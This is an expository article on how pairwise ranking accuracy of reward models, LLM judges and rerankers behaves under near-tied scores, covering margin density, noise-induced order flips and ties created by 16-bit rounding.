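# How pairwise ranking accuracy behaves when scores are nearly tied

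## What pairwise accuracy measures and where near-ties come from

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of items that an automatic scorer puts in the same order as a trusted ordering, the reference, which usually comes from human judgments or verified answers. Researchers use it to evaluate reward models, which are trained on preferences to give responses numerical scores. They also use it for LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score responses or choose the better of two, and for metrics that grade machine translations.

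Pairwise accuracy uses only the sign of each score difference, so a pair separated by 0.001 counts as much as a pair separated by 10. When many pairs are nearly tied, a tiny change in the scores can therefore reorder them and change the accuracy, while a large change to the scores of widely separated pairs can leave it unchanged if their order stays the same.

### From scores to a percentage

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layers have been replaced with one that outputs a single number (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*). The number has no natural unit, so a score of 2.6 means little without another score to compare it to. An LLM judge produces text, from which the evaluator extracts a result. In pointwise use, the judge receives one response and returns a score, such as a whole number from 0 to 100. In pairwise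 use, it receives two responses and selects the better one or, if the prompt allows it, returns a tie.

Each test pair consists of one prompt and two responses. Datasets label the response preferred in the reference "chosen" and the other "rejected". The scorer rates each response separately, and the margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) defines pairwise accuracy as the share of test pairs with a positive margin.

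In an invented example, six responses to one prompt each have a human rating out of 10, which serves as the reference, and a score from a reward model.

| Response | Reference rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4.10 |
| B | 8 | 4.15 |
| C | 7 | 2.60 |
| D | 4 | 2.58 |
| E | 2 | 0.40 |
| F | 1 | 1.90 |

Six items make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. The quality gap is the difference between two items on the reference scale, which is separate from the margin.

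| Pair (preferred first) | Quality gap | Margin | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | −0.05 | wrong |
| A, C | 2 | 1.50 | right |
| A, D | 5 | 1.52 | right |
| A, E | 7 | 3.70 | right |
| A, F | 8 | 2.20 | right |
| B, C | 1 | 1.55 | right |
| B, D | 4 | 1.57 | right |
| B, E | 6 | 3.75 | right |
| B, F | 7 | 2.25 | right |
| C, D | 3 | 0.02 | right |
| C, E | 5 | 2.20 | right |
| C, F | 6 | 0.70 | right |
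| D, E | 2 | 2.18 | right |
| D, F | 3 | 0.68 | right |
| E, F | 1 | −1.50 | wrong |

Thirteen of the 15 pairs are ordered correctly, so the accuracy is 86.7%. If D's score rises by 0.03, to 2.61, C and D swap order and the accuracy drops to 80%. If A's and B's scores both fall by a whole point, no pair changes order and the accuracy stays at 86.7%.

An exact tie is a pair of items with the same score, and the example has none. A near-tie is a pair whose score difference is small compared with the noise or the change under study. The margin of 0.02 between C and D is a near-tie if rerunning the scorer typically moves scores by 0.03, but not if the scores repeat to four decimal places.

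### The link to Kendall's tau

Statisticians call a pair concordant when the scorer and the reference order it alike, and discordant when they order it oppositely. A pair that is tied on either side is neither. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. (Several variants exist that differ in their treatment of ties.)

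Without ties, tau and accuracy carry the same information. Write C for the concordant pairs, D for the discordant ones and N for the total. Every pair is one or the other, so D = N − C, and

tau = (C − D) / N = (2C − N) / N = 2 × accuracy − 1.

Rearranging gives accuracy = (1 + tau) / 2. In the example, tau is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.733, so accuracy is (1 + 0.733)/2 = 0.867, as before. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, derive the same identity for machine translation, where each item is a whole translation system scored by its average over many sentences. They ignore ties because two such averages are almost never equal. Scores for single responses are often equal, and the identity fails when they are.

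### What the sign leaves out

Adding 100 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so their signs and the accuracy stay the same. Any strictly increasing transformation h also preserves accuracy, since h(a) > h(b) exactly when a > b. For example, the accuracy stays at 13/15 if an evaluator doubles the scores, exponentiates them or squashes them into the range from 0 to 1.

The logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, does change the margins, however. It shrinks the 0.05 between A and B to about 0.0008 and the 0.02 between C and D to about 0.0013, which makes A and B the closest pair instead of C and D. Whether a margin is small therefore depends on the scale, so an evaluator has to compare it with noise from the same scorer on the same scale.

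Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model used to pick the best of several responses needs to be right only up to a monotonic transformation, because only the order of its scores matters. When a language model is trained against the scores, the gaps between them matter too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still separate the likely outputs so little that training becomes extremely slow, slower than with a much less accurate model whose scores are more spread out. The proofs assume exact gradients and in part a simplified language model, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters gave consistent results.

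RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) is the standard early example of scoring by accuracy alone. Each entry is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, and a model wins the entry if it scores the chosen response higher. Each subset's result is the percentage of wins, so a random scorer gets 50%. The final score is a weighted average over sections for chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, plus a collection of older test sets at half weight. Lambert and colleagues also published the underlying scores and plotted their distributions, so readers could inspect the margins, but the leaderboard ranked more than 80 models without using them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether a model scores the best of four responses highest, and adds a subset in which the size of the margins affects the result.

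### Why equal items are a coin toss

Most reward models learn from human choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item i a strength r and sets the chance that one item beats another to a logistic function of the difference in strength:

P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

When two strengths are equal, the two terms in the denominator are the same and the chance is one half. A difference of 0.02, as between C and D, gives 50.5%, and a difference of 1.50 gives about 82%. Adding a constant to every strength does not change these probabilities, but doubling every strength raises the 82% to 95% without changing the order.

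According to Sun and colleagues, the formula assumes that each annotator perceives the quality of a response with some personal bias, and that the difference between the biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution centred on zero. When the responses are equally good, the bias alone decides which is preferred, and it is equally likely to favour either one. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives a slightly different model, but each of two equally good responses still has a 50% chance of being preferred.

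Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability this model gives to the human choice. That loss is 0.683 for a margin of 0.02 and 0.703 for a margin of −0.02. The losses differ by only 0.02, but pairwise accuracy counts the first pair as correct and the second as wrong.

If annotators label equally good responses at random, no scorer can expect to agree with more than half of those labels. Sun and colleagues calculate how accurately annotators label pairs when both responses come from one language model and their quality is normally distributed. Annotators label about 67.5% of pairs correctly when the variance of quality, multiplied by the square of their sensitivity to it, equals 1, and about 84% when the product is 10. The first figure is close to the ceilings of 60 to 70% that Lambert and colleagues give for older preference test sets, which they attribute to disagreement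 among annotators. Near-equal quality probably doesn't fully explain that disagreement. Oprea and Bâra point out that some annotators like detailed answers and others favour strict refusals. People who differ in taste will disagree even about pairs that none of them finds close.

### Four sources of near-ties

A margin near zero may come from items of equal quality, a coarse score scale, rounding in the computation, or a scorer that cannot distinguish the items. These causes look the same in a list of scores but need different remedies.

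**Equal quality.** Sometimes the items are equally good, and then a near-tie is the correct output. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, counted how often this seems to happen in translation, using expert translators' error annotations from a 2022 evaluation campaign. For English to German, 53% of about 120,000 pairs of translations of the same sentence had identical human scores. In 40% of all pairs, neither translation contained an error, which is about the strongest evidence of equal quality available. The remaining 13% is weaker evidence because the human score adds up errors weighted by severity, so translations with quite different faults can get the same total.

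**A coarse score scale.** A scorer that uses few distinct values will often give both items in a pair the same score. On those same translations, Deutsch and colleagues found ties in only 0.1 to 1.3% of pairs for two metrics that predict a continuous number, but in roughly 47 to 70% for metrics that prompt GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for a score. Translation quality cannot explain the difference, since both kinds of metric scored the same translations. *IsoVRBench* (2026) shows a similar spread among nine reward models for video, from no ties at all to ties on 61% of pairs. *Think Before You Score* (2026) attributes ties in a reward model for generated images to the model rating each candidate on its own, which puts nearly equivalent candidates on the same step of the scale. Having fewer ties does not prove that a continuous metric judges more finely, because it almost never returns the same number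 twice and so gives very small margins where a coarser scale would give exact ties.

A judge that gives two responses exactly the same score can often still rank them when it compares them directly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a GPT-5 judge that scored responses from 0 to 100 and gave identical scores to 67% of pairs. The researchers then showed the judge both responses at once and let it answer A, B or tie. On 3,662 pairs that had tied in pointwise scoring but had a reference preference, it chose A or B 97.9% of the time and reached 78.5% accuracy. Direct comparison therefore recovered much of the order lost to ties, but accuracy was lower where the quality gap was small (66.3%) than where it was large (94.1%).

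Averaging repeated scores is another way to get a finer scale. *IRPM* (2026), which trains a language model to score responses against a rubric, reports exact ties on 8.2% of pairs with one score per response and on 0.47% with the mean of eight scores. Random variation between samples also breaks ties, so fewer ties do not necessarily mean better rankings.

**Rounding in computation.** The model's calculation would yield two different scores, but the computer stores them with too few digits to distinguish them. If the software in the example kept one decimal place, C at 2.60 and D at 2.58 would both become 2.6. This is a spurious tie, an exact tie that rounding creates between scores that would otherwise differ. Real systems round in binary, and the 16-bit number formats common in machine learning leave noticeable gaps between neighbouring values. Lambert and colleagues ran their reward models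 at 16 bits, which makes such ties possible but doesn't show that any occurred. An evaluator can undo rounding, unlike a coarse scale, by repeating the calculation at higher precision.

The margin can be close to zero even when the quality gap is large, because the scorer cannot tell the items apart. In the example, C and D are three rating points apart but nearly tied in score. This may also happen with code. In much of RewardBench's reasoning section, the chosen program works, the rejected one has a bug, and the two texts differ by only one or two tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). A model that misses the bug has almost no other basis for scoring the programs differently. The best reward models still reached 97% accuracy on that section, while the worst fell to 35%, so the difficulty comes at least partly from the scorer rather than the pair.

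Low accuracy alone does not establish this fourth source. A scorer with no information about a set of pairs should get about 50%, but some models do far worse. Starling-RM-34B, one of the reward models in RewardBench, got 91.9% on 37 pairs of chat responses with fairly close ratings. On 134 pairs in which the rejected response looks good but answers a slightly different prompt, it got 31.3%, more than four standard errors below chance. Its scores reflected a difference between the responses but usually ranked the wrong one higher, as with the margin of −1.50 between E and F. A finer scale or higher precision would not fix that.

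## Estimating how far a small score change can move the accuracy

The effect of a small score change on accuracy depends on the density of margins near zero. An evaluator who knows that density can predict the effect before making the change.

### A shift in every margin

The density f describes how the margins spread out. A narrow interval of width w around a value m contains a share of about f(m)·w of all pairs. The distribution function F(m) is the share of pairs with a margin of m or less. A pair is correct when its margin is positive, so

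accuracy = 1 − F(0).

Suppose every margin rises by a small amount d. Two items swap places exactly when their margin crosses zero, a fact that *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) states formally for any ranking built from scores. The pairs that cross are those whose old margin lay between −d and 0, and their share is

F(0) − F(−d) ≈ f(0)·d.

Accuracy rises by that amount, or falls by about as much if every margin drops by d. The approximation assumes that the density is roughly constant between −d and 0 and that there are no exact ties, which would concentrate pairs at zero.

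Adding a constant to every score does not shift the margins. Margins shift when a change favours the responses that the reference prefers, and real changes rarely do so uniformly. Suppose a new version of a reward model adds d to the score of the longer response in each pair. The margin rises where the preferred response is longer and falls where it is shorter. About f(0)·d of the pairs change order between the two versions. If p is the share of close pairs in which the preferred response is longer, accuracy changes by about f(0)·d·(2p − 1). With p = 0.6, that is a fifth of the share of pairs that change order, and with p = 0.5, accuracy hardly changes.

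*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) measured how irrelevant text shifts the margins of language models that also read images. Adding such text to a question changed its margin m to roughly a·m + b, where a positive margin means an affirmative answer. Multiplying by a positive a changes no signs, but adding b moves the boundary between the answers from 0 to −b/a on the original scale, so the effective shift d is b/a. Across the models and benchmarks tested, answers flipped most often on questions with the smallest original margins and less often as the margins grew.

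### Gross flips and net change under noise

Rerunning an LLM judge, for example, adds a random error to each margin. Write e for the error on one pair, and suppose that it is independent of the margin, averages zero and has standard deviation s. An error of e carries a margin across zero if the margin lies between 0 and −e. That interval has length |e|, so errors of this size flip a share of about f(0)·|e| of the pairs they hit. When the errors follow a normal distribution, the average of |e| is s·√(2/π), or about 0.80·s, which gives

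gross flips ≈ f(0)·s·√(2/π).

The change in accuracy needs one more term. For a single value of e, the error acts like a shift of e, and a shift changes accuracy by about f(0)·e − f′(0)·e²/2, where f′(0) is the slope of the density at zero. Positive and negative errors cancel in the term with e. The average of e² is s², so

net change ≈ −f′(0)·s²/2.

The total number of flipped pairs is first order in the noise size s because it counts flips in both directions. For accuracy, a correct pair that becomes wrong offsets a wrong pair that becomes correct, so the net change depends on the imbalance between pairs just above zero and those just below it. Within a distance s of zero, the relative imbalance is also proportional to s, so the net change is second order in s. If a scorer is right well over half the time, the density usually rises through zero, so barely correct pairs outnumber barely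 wrong ones and noise lowers the accuracy.

If a scorer's margins follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, its accuracy is 84.1%, and the margin density f and its derivative f′ both equal 0.242 at zero.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Pairs flipped | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 0.03 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.12 points |
| 0.2 | 3.9% | 0.47 points |

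Doubling the noise in the scores doubles the number of pairs whose order flips and roughly quadruples the loss in accuracy. On 10,000 pairs with noise of 0.1, about 103 correct pairs would become wrong and about 91 wrong pairs would become correct. Accuracy would fall by only about 0.12 percentage points, or 12 pairs, so an evaluator who tracked only accuracy would miss nearly all of the roughly 194 flips.

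These figures compare a noisy run with a noiseless one. Two runs with equal, independent noise have the same expected accuracy, so the expected net change between them is zero. But they disagree on more pairs than a noisy and a noiseless run do, because the difference between two independent errors has √2 times the standard deviation of one error. With noise of 0.1, they disagree on 2.7% of pairs. Likewise, if each response's score has an independent error with standard deviation t, the error in the margin has standard deviation t·√2. Accuracy on a particular test set can also change by chance, since 2.7% of 2,000 pairs is about 55 flips, which seldom split evenly between gains and losses.

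*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) derives a similar count of flips in a language model's choice of next token. Its formula has an extra factor of one half because it uses the gap between the leading token and the runner-up, which is never negative, so only a decrease can cause a flip. Folding a two-sided distribution of margins at zero doubles the density there, which cancels the one half and makes the two formulas agree. The formula predicts flips fairly well in compressed models, where the typical measured flip rate was 0.93 to 1.09 times the predicted rate, depending on the text.

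### Three scorers with the same accuracy

Accuracy is the share of margins above zero, and it doesn't measure how many are close to zero. The "wide" scorer below is the one from the noise table. The "narrow" scorer has normally distributed margins with a mean and standard deviation both equal to 0.1. The "split" scorer has no margins near zero, and its margins are evenly spread within each range given.

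| | Wide | Narrow | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | mean 1, sd 1 | mean 0.1, sd 0.1 | 84.1% from 0.5 to 2.25; 15.9% from −1.5 to −0.5 |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Density at zero | 0.242 | 2.42 | 0 |
| Effect on accuracy of adding 0.05 to every margin | +1.2 points | +9.2 points | none |
| Pairs flipped by noise of sd 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.2% | almost none |
| Effect of that noise on accuracy | −0.12 points | −8.1 points | almost none |

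For the wide scorer, f(0)·d is 0.242 × 0.05 = 0.0121, or 1.21 points, very close to the exact gain of 1.18. For the narrow scorer, it predicts a gain of 12.1 points, but the exact gain is 9.2, because the shift is half a standard deviation and the density falls noticeably between 0 and −0.05. Including the second-order term, −f′(0)·d²/2, brings the prediction to 9.1. The noise formulas are also less accurate when the noise is as large as the spread of the margins, as with the narrow scorer. Their prediction of 19.3% flips is close, but they predict a loss of 12.1 points when the true loss is 8.1.

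Adding 0.4 to every margin would raise the wide scorer's accuracy by 7.8 points but would not change the split scorer's, so finding the same accuracy twice is weak evidence that the scores have stayed the same.

*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) reports a case in which a large shift in probability flipped few decisions. The study tested how facts about people, such as whether someone is a caregiver, altered language models' choices in medical allocation. On the caregiver attribute, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest average shift in probability of any model and attribute, but its decision flipped in only 19% of cases, compared with 81% for GPT-5-mini. The paper attributes this to DeepSeek's starting probabilities, which in some test conditions were so far below the 0.5 threshold that even a large increase did not bring them up to it.

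### Why the spread of the scores matters

Dividing all the wide scorer's scores by ten gives exactly the narrow scorer's margins, so the two could be the same model with scores in different units. A shift of 0.05 is 5% of a standard deviation for the wide scorer and half a standard deviation for the narrow one. The wide scorer would need a shift of 0.5 to gain the same 9.2 points. The product f(0)·d is the same in either unit, because dividing the scores by ten divides d by ten and multiplies the density by ten. A shift can't be interpreted without the density, or at least the spread.

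Reward models do not share a scale, so *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) uses margins only to summarise results within each of the 27 reward models and preference-tuned language models it examines. It compares models using accuracy and log-odds computed from the direction of each preference, neither of which depends on the scale.

Another option is to normalise the rewards within each prompt, over all its responses, before computing the metrics, as *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) does. Dividing by the spread enlarges the margins on prompts where all the scores are close, so a pair may stop looking like a near-tie without having become any more stable. An evaluator who normalises the margins this way has to normalise the noise by the same factors.

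Scale also complicates a result in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which compares two reward models built from the same base model and preference data. One used the standard Bradley–Terry loss, and the other used an ordinal loss that accounts for the strength of each preference. On RewardBench, the ordinal model made 282 errors and the standard one 433. The average size of a wrong margin was 0.501 for the ordinal model and 3.827 for the standard one, whose worst errors reached about 20. The paper concludes that the ordinal model errs mainly on ambiguous pairs. That is plausible, but the wrong margins would also be smaller if ordinal training compressed all the scores. Dividing each model's margins by their spread would help separate the two explanations. The drop in the number of errors doesn't need this check, because it depends only on the signs of the margins.

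### Estimating the density at zero

The simplest estimate comes from one bar of a histogram. Choose a half-width h, count the pairs with margins between −h and h, and divide by the number of pairs N and the width of the bar. If the count is k,

estimated f(0) = k / (2hN).

If the pairs are independent, k is a binomial count. With q = k/N, the standard error of the estimate is √(q(1 − q)/N) / (2h). When q is small, the relative error is about 1/√k, which is about 10% with 100 pairs in the bar and about 20% with 25.

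For the wide scorer with 2,000 test pairs and h = 0.1, about 97 pairs should fall in the bar. The estimate is then 0.242 with a standard error of 0.024, so a shift of 0.05 should change the accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, give or take 0.12. Narrowing the bar to h = 0.02 leaves about 19 pairs and more than doubles the standard error.

A wider bar reduces the sampling error but may no longer reflect the density at zero. With h = 0.6, the split scorer's bar would catch about 6% of the pairs, all at least 0.5 from zero, and the estimate would be 0.05 instead of 0. Centring the bar on zero cancels the effect of a steady slope, which raises the count on one side as much as it lowers it on the other. The remaining bias is about f″(0)·h²/6, where f″ is the second derivative of the density. One check is to try several widths and see whether the estimate stays about the same.

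The slope f′(0), which the net change depends on, is much harder to estimate. Counting the pairs from 0 to h, subtracting those from −h to 0 and dividing by N·h² gives an estimate. In the example with h = 0.1, the expected counts are about 51 and 46. Their difference has a standard error of about 10, which is too large to determine the sign of the slope. Widening the bar to h = 0.5 gives a usable estimate of 0.23 ± 0.04 for this scorer. Two thousand pairs are thus enough to predict the gross flips from fairly small noise, but the predicted net change will be rough unless the density is smooth over a wide range.

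If the shift has a known size d, one can also add d to each margin in the test set and recompute the accuracy directly. This amounts to counting the margins between −d and 0. This method doesn't assume a constant density, but it uses fewer pairs. With d = 0.05, only about 24 of the 2,000 pairs fall in that range, so the estimate has an error of about 20%.

Published results sometimes allow a rough estimate. *WildReward* (2026) reports that discarding predictions with a score difference below 0.2 left about half of them and raised accuracy on those to 87%. About half of the margins therefore lie between −0.2 and 0.2, an average density of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 over that interval. At that density, a shift of 0.01 in every margin would move the accuracy by about 1.25 percentage points. An interval that contains half the data is too wide for a good estimate, so this gives little more than the order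 of magnitude.

Pairs that share a prompt or a response are not independent, so the binomial formula will usually understate the error. The 15 pairs in the first section's example came from only six responses, and one unusual score affects five pairs. Resampling whole prompts and recomputing the estimate each time gives a better measure of the error.

Low-precision scores cause a different problem by making margins pile up at zero and leaving a gap beside it. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), the smallest margin in a model's output was exactly zero for 38% of test items because the software returned log-probabilities in a 16-bit format. With 16-bit scores, Felicio's method of extrapolating the density to zero margin gave an impossible negative value for 50 of 54 model-text combinations, so Felicio computed the last layer at 32 bits for all margin analyses. An evaluator should check for such gaps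 before trusting a bar near zero.

### Sign and average margin as separate measurements

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) treats pairwise accuracy and the average margin as two separate quantities to estimate. Both depend on the model, the scoring rule and the distribution of pairs.

Li tested eight Qwen2.5 language models on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, using a base version and an instruction-tuned version at each of four sizes. Each response's score was the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to it. The main experiment gave all models the prompts as plain text, and a further test used Qwen's built-in chat format.

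| Model | Accuracy, plain | Average margin, plain | Accuracy, chat | Average margin, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, instruction-tuned | 72.32% | 0.267 | 77.17% | 0.501 |
| 7B, base | 72.62% | 0.201 | 73.24% | 0.218 |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | 77.05% | 0.350 | 77.83% | 0.689 |

With plain prompts, the tuned 3B model is 0.3 points less accurate than the base 7B model, a difference well within the sampling error. Its average margin is clearly larger, with a 95% interval of 0.236 to 0.296, compared with 0.182 to 0.221 for the 7B model. Margins are measured in log-probability per token for every model here, so comparing them is fairer than comparing raw reward scores.

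The chat format nearly doubled the tuned 7B model's average margin but raised its accuracy by only 0.8 points. It raised the tuned 3B model's average margin by less but its accuracy by 4.9 points. A uniform shift in each model's margins could produce this contrast only if the 3B model had many more margins just below zero than the 7B model. The format may instead have enlarged margins that were already positive in the 7B model. The averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Li gives no sampling intervals for the chat results.

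Li warns that a few very improbable responses, rare tokens or differences in length can dominate an average margin, and suggests clipping extreme values, using robust averages or reporting the whole distribution. The whole distribution is the most useful for predicting flips, because accuracy and average margin together do not determine the density of margins at zero. For example, the wide and split scorers both have an accuracy of 84.1% and an average margin of about 1, but adding 0.05 to every margin changes the accuracy of only one of them.

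### An experiment with rank-normalised scores

The same reasoning applies to a learned scorer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, use a target score to define the correct order. A pair's quality gap, which they call its margin, is the difference between its two target scores. They show that a learned scorer orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating this gap is smaller than the gap itself. Accuracy is therefore at least the share of pairs that meet this condition.

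This guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the density, but it is conservative. If the wide scorer's margins are the target and noise of 0.1 is the error, the error exceeds the gap in 3.9% of pairs. Only half of those pairs flip, because the error moves the margin away from zero in the other half.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the role of the gaps on synthetic data. They generated 16 random items, each of which served both as a context and as a possible response. A small neural network supplied the target scores, which lay between −1 and 1. For each context, they also made a rank-normalised target by sorting the 16 responses and replacing each score with

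−1 + 2 × rank / 16.

This keeps the order and spaces neighbouring responses exactly 0.125 apart. They then drew comparisons from the Bradley–Terry model for each target, trained networks of the same design on them, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

The networks trained on rank-normalised scores ordered substantially more pairs correctly, though the advantage shrank as the number of training comparisons grew. The advantage was larger on the 10% of pairs with the smallest quality gaps, and on the smallest 30%, than over all pairs. The networks also needed much less data to reach a given accuracy on those close pairs. The paper plots these results as curves without stating the values, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size in points is not.

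The direction of the result fits the argument that small gaps are the easiest to reverse, but rank normalisation did more than give the networks more room for error on the closest pairs. It also made the training labels for those pairs more reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better of two responses wins 53.1% of comparisons when their scores differ by 0.125, and 50.2% when they differ by 0.01. Rank normalisation also stretched the scores of every context over the same range, from −0.875 to 1, which may have widened many of the larger gaps.

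Rank-normalising a finished scorer's output would not bring the same benefit, because it leaves the order unchanged. Two responses that swap places when the scorer is rerun would still swap ranks, even though the normalised ranks are 0.125 apart.

Larger margins do not guarantee higher accuracy on real data either. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, and tested them all on UltraFeedback pairs. The model trained on HH-RLHF, which emphasises safety, had an average margin of 10.8 and an accuracy of 74.0%. The model trained on SHP had a smaller average margin, 8.8, but a higher accuracy, 78.4%. The researchers attribute the difference in accuracy to coverage, meaning that the SHP comparisons contained more of the distinctions that mattered in the test. The model trained on UltraFeedback had both the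 largest average margin, 11.3, and the highest accuracy, 82.2%. Training gave each model its own score scale, so the accuracies are easier to compare than the margins.

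## Removing ties and flips caused by computer arithmetic

Rounding inside the model adds a small error to each score, which can reverse the order of two items whose scores are close. Rounding the finished scores can make the two items tie but cannot reverse them, because a larger number never rounds to a lower value than a smaller number does.

### How rounding makes different scores equal

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a power of two and a fraction, and the number of bits in the fraction limits the precision. Of the two common 16-bit formats, BF16, which is widely used in language models, has 7 fraction bits and FP16 has 10. The 32-bit format FP32 has 23. BF16 therefore has 2⁷ = 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. From 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ⁺¹ they are 2ᵏ⁻⁷ apart, so the gap doubles at each power of two.

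| Scores between | Gap in BF16 | Gap in FP16 | Gap in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.0039 | 0.00049 | 0.00000006 |
| 4 and 8 | 0.031 | 0.0039 | 0.0000005 |
| 16 and 32 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.000002 |

Adding a constant to every score changes no margin in exact arithmetic, but it can create ties in BF16. In the first section's example, C (2.60) and D (2.58) stay distinct in BF16 because neighboring values between 2 and 4 are 0.016 apart. If every score were 16 higher, C and D would both round to 18.625, and A and B would both round to 20.125. The scorer would then have 12 pairs right, one wrong and two tied, instead of 13 right and two wrong.

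The density of margins at zero, f(0), also predicts the number of spurious ties. Suppose that all the scores lie in a range where the gap is g. Two scores a distance m apart, with m smaller than g, round to the same value with a probability of about 1 − m/g. Averaging over the margins near zero gives

spurious ties ≈ f(0)·g.

The wide scorer in the previous section has a density of 0.242. BF16 would tie about 0.8% of its pairs if the scores lay between 4 and 8, and 3% if they lay between 16 and 32.

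Many scorers make this worse by passing their raw output, the logit, through a sigmoid (logistic) function. Logits of 7 and 8 are 32 BF16 steps apart, but their sigmoids are 0.9991 and 0.9997. BF16 has no values between 0.9961 and 1, so both scores round to exactly 1, as does the score for any logit above about 6.24. A softmax over two options has the same problem, since it equals the sigmoid of the difference between their logits. Scores near 0 are affected much less because BF16 values around 0.01 are only 0.00006 apart. The ties are therefore mainly among the items the scorer rates highest.

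### What these ties did to a retrieval benchmark

*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on search rankings. In the main tests, a model scored a fixed set of candidate documents for each query and was judged on how close to the top it placed the relevant ones. Three of the five models were rerankers, which read the query and a document together. Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B ends with a softmax, while bge-reranker-v2-m3 and gte-multilingual-reranker-base end with a sigmoid. The other two, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and multilingual-e5-large, turn the query and the document into separate vectors and multiply them. For one query, Qwen3-Reranker in BF16 gave at least 19 documents the same score, 0.99609375.

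Standard benchmark software breaks such ties arbitrarily. Yang and colleagues instead calculate the expected score, which is the average over every possible order of the tied documents. They also report the range, which is the difference between the best and worst scores across those orders, and the bias, which is the software's score minus the expected score.

Suppose two documents tie for first place and only one is relevant. The reciprocal rank, 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document, is either 1 or 0.5. The expected score is 0.75 and the range is 0.5. If the software happens to put the relevant document first, the bias is +0.25.

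The table shows results on MIRACLReranking, which has 717 English queries with 100 candidates each. Scores are nDCG@10, scaled here from 0 to 100. Only the first ten results count, and a relevant document counts for more the higher it ranks. In the repaired version, the model still runs in BF16 but computes the final scoring step in FP32.

| Model | FP32 | BF16, reported | BF16, expected | BF16, range | Repaired, expected | Repaired, range |
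|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker | 73.53 | 75.04 | 68.38 | 25.59 | 73.35 | 1.13 |
| bge-reranker | 74.61 | 75.59 | 74.54 | 3.90 | 74.57 | 0.16 |
| gte-reranker | 74.14 | 74.48 | 74.22 | 0.97 | 74.34 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 63.94 | 64.52 | 63.98 | 1.90 | 64.01 | 0.00 |
| multilingual-e5 | 64.78 | 65.70 | 64.81 | 4.62 | 64.80 | 0.00 |

The reported BF16 scores put Qwen3-Reranker ahead of gte, 75.04 to 74.48. The expected scores, which average over the possible orders of tied items, put gte ahead, 74.22 to 68.38. FP32 scores also put gte ahead, but by only 0.6 points instead of 5.8. The expected BF16 scores exaggerate the lead because averaging gives a fair score for the rounded output but cannot recover distinctions that rounding removed. The repair recovers most of these distinctions and puts gte about 1 point ahead.

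For Qwen3-Reranker, the bias was 6.66 points on nDCG@10 and 9.08 points on MRR@10. The repair cut the range on MRR@10 from 38.03 points to 1.21.

### Why the order of the file inflated the scores

When documents tie, the benchmark software keeps them in the order they appear in the data. On AskUbuntuDupQuestions, a set of 375 queries with 20 candidates each, the code that builds the candidate list puts every relevant item before every irrelevant one. Relevant items were therefore ranked above any irrelevant items they tied with, and the reported score was the highest that any ordering of the tied documents could give. For multilingual-e5, the reported score on the benchmark's measure of precision in the first three results was 31.31, compared with an expected score of 29.47 and an FP32 score of 29.13.

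Relevant passages also tend to come earlier in the MIRACL data, which Yang and colleagues think probably explains the positive bias there. Ties can also lower reported scores. Over ten other retrieval datasets, the average reported nDCG@10 for bge-reranker in BF16 was 43.70, slightly below the expected 43.81.

Preference data can have the same fault, because datasets often store the chosen response first and software that looks for the highest score often returns the first of two equal ones. In the example with 16 added to each score, such software would count both ties as correct and report 14 of 15 pairs correct, or 93.3%. If the preferred response were stored second, it would count both ties as wrong and report 80%. The accuracy before rounding was 86.7%.

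### Where to convert to FP32

The repair takes about one line of code and little time. Yang and colleagues converted about a billion 16-bit numbers to FP32 in 5 milliseconds on one H200 GPU. The repair doesn't remove every tie, because the numbers that enter the final step are already in BF16. On the ten other datasets, Qwen3-Reranker's first 100 results had an average of 81.3 distinct scores in BF16, 84.1 after the repair and 99.9 in full FP32. The repair hardly changed the correlation with the FP32 ranking over the whole list. The large gain on MIRACL came from separating documents near the top, where the softmax had compressed the scores.

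Yang and colleagues argue that ranking by raw logits would do no better than the repair, because different 16-bit logits give different sigmoids in FP32. This is true for moderate logits but not for very large ones. For example, logits of 18 and 19 both give exactly 1 in FP32. An evaluator with access to the logits can avoid these ties by ranking by the logits instead.

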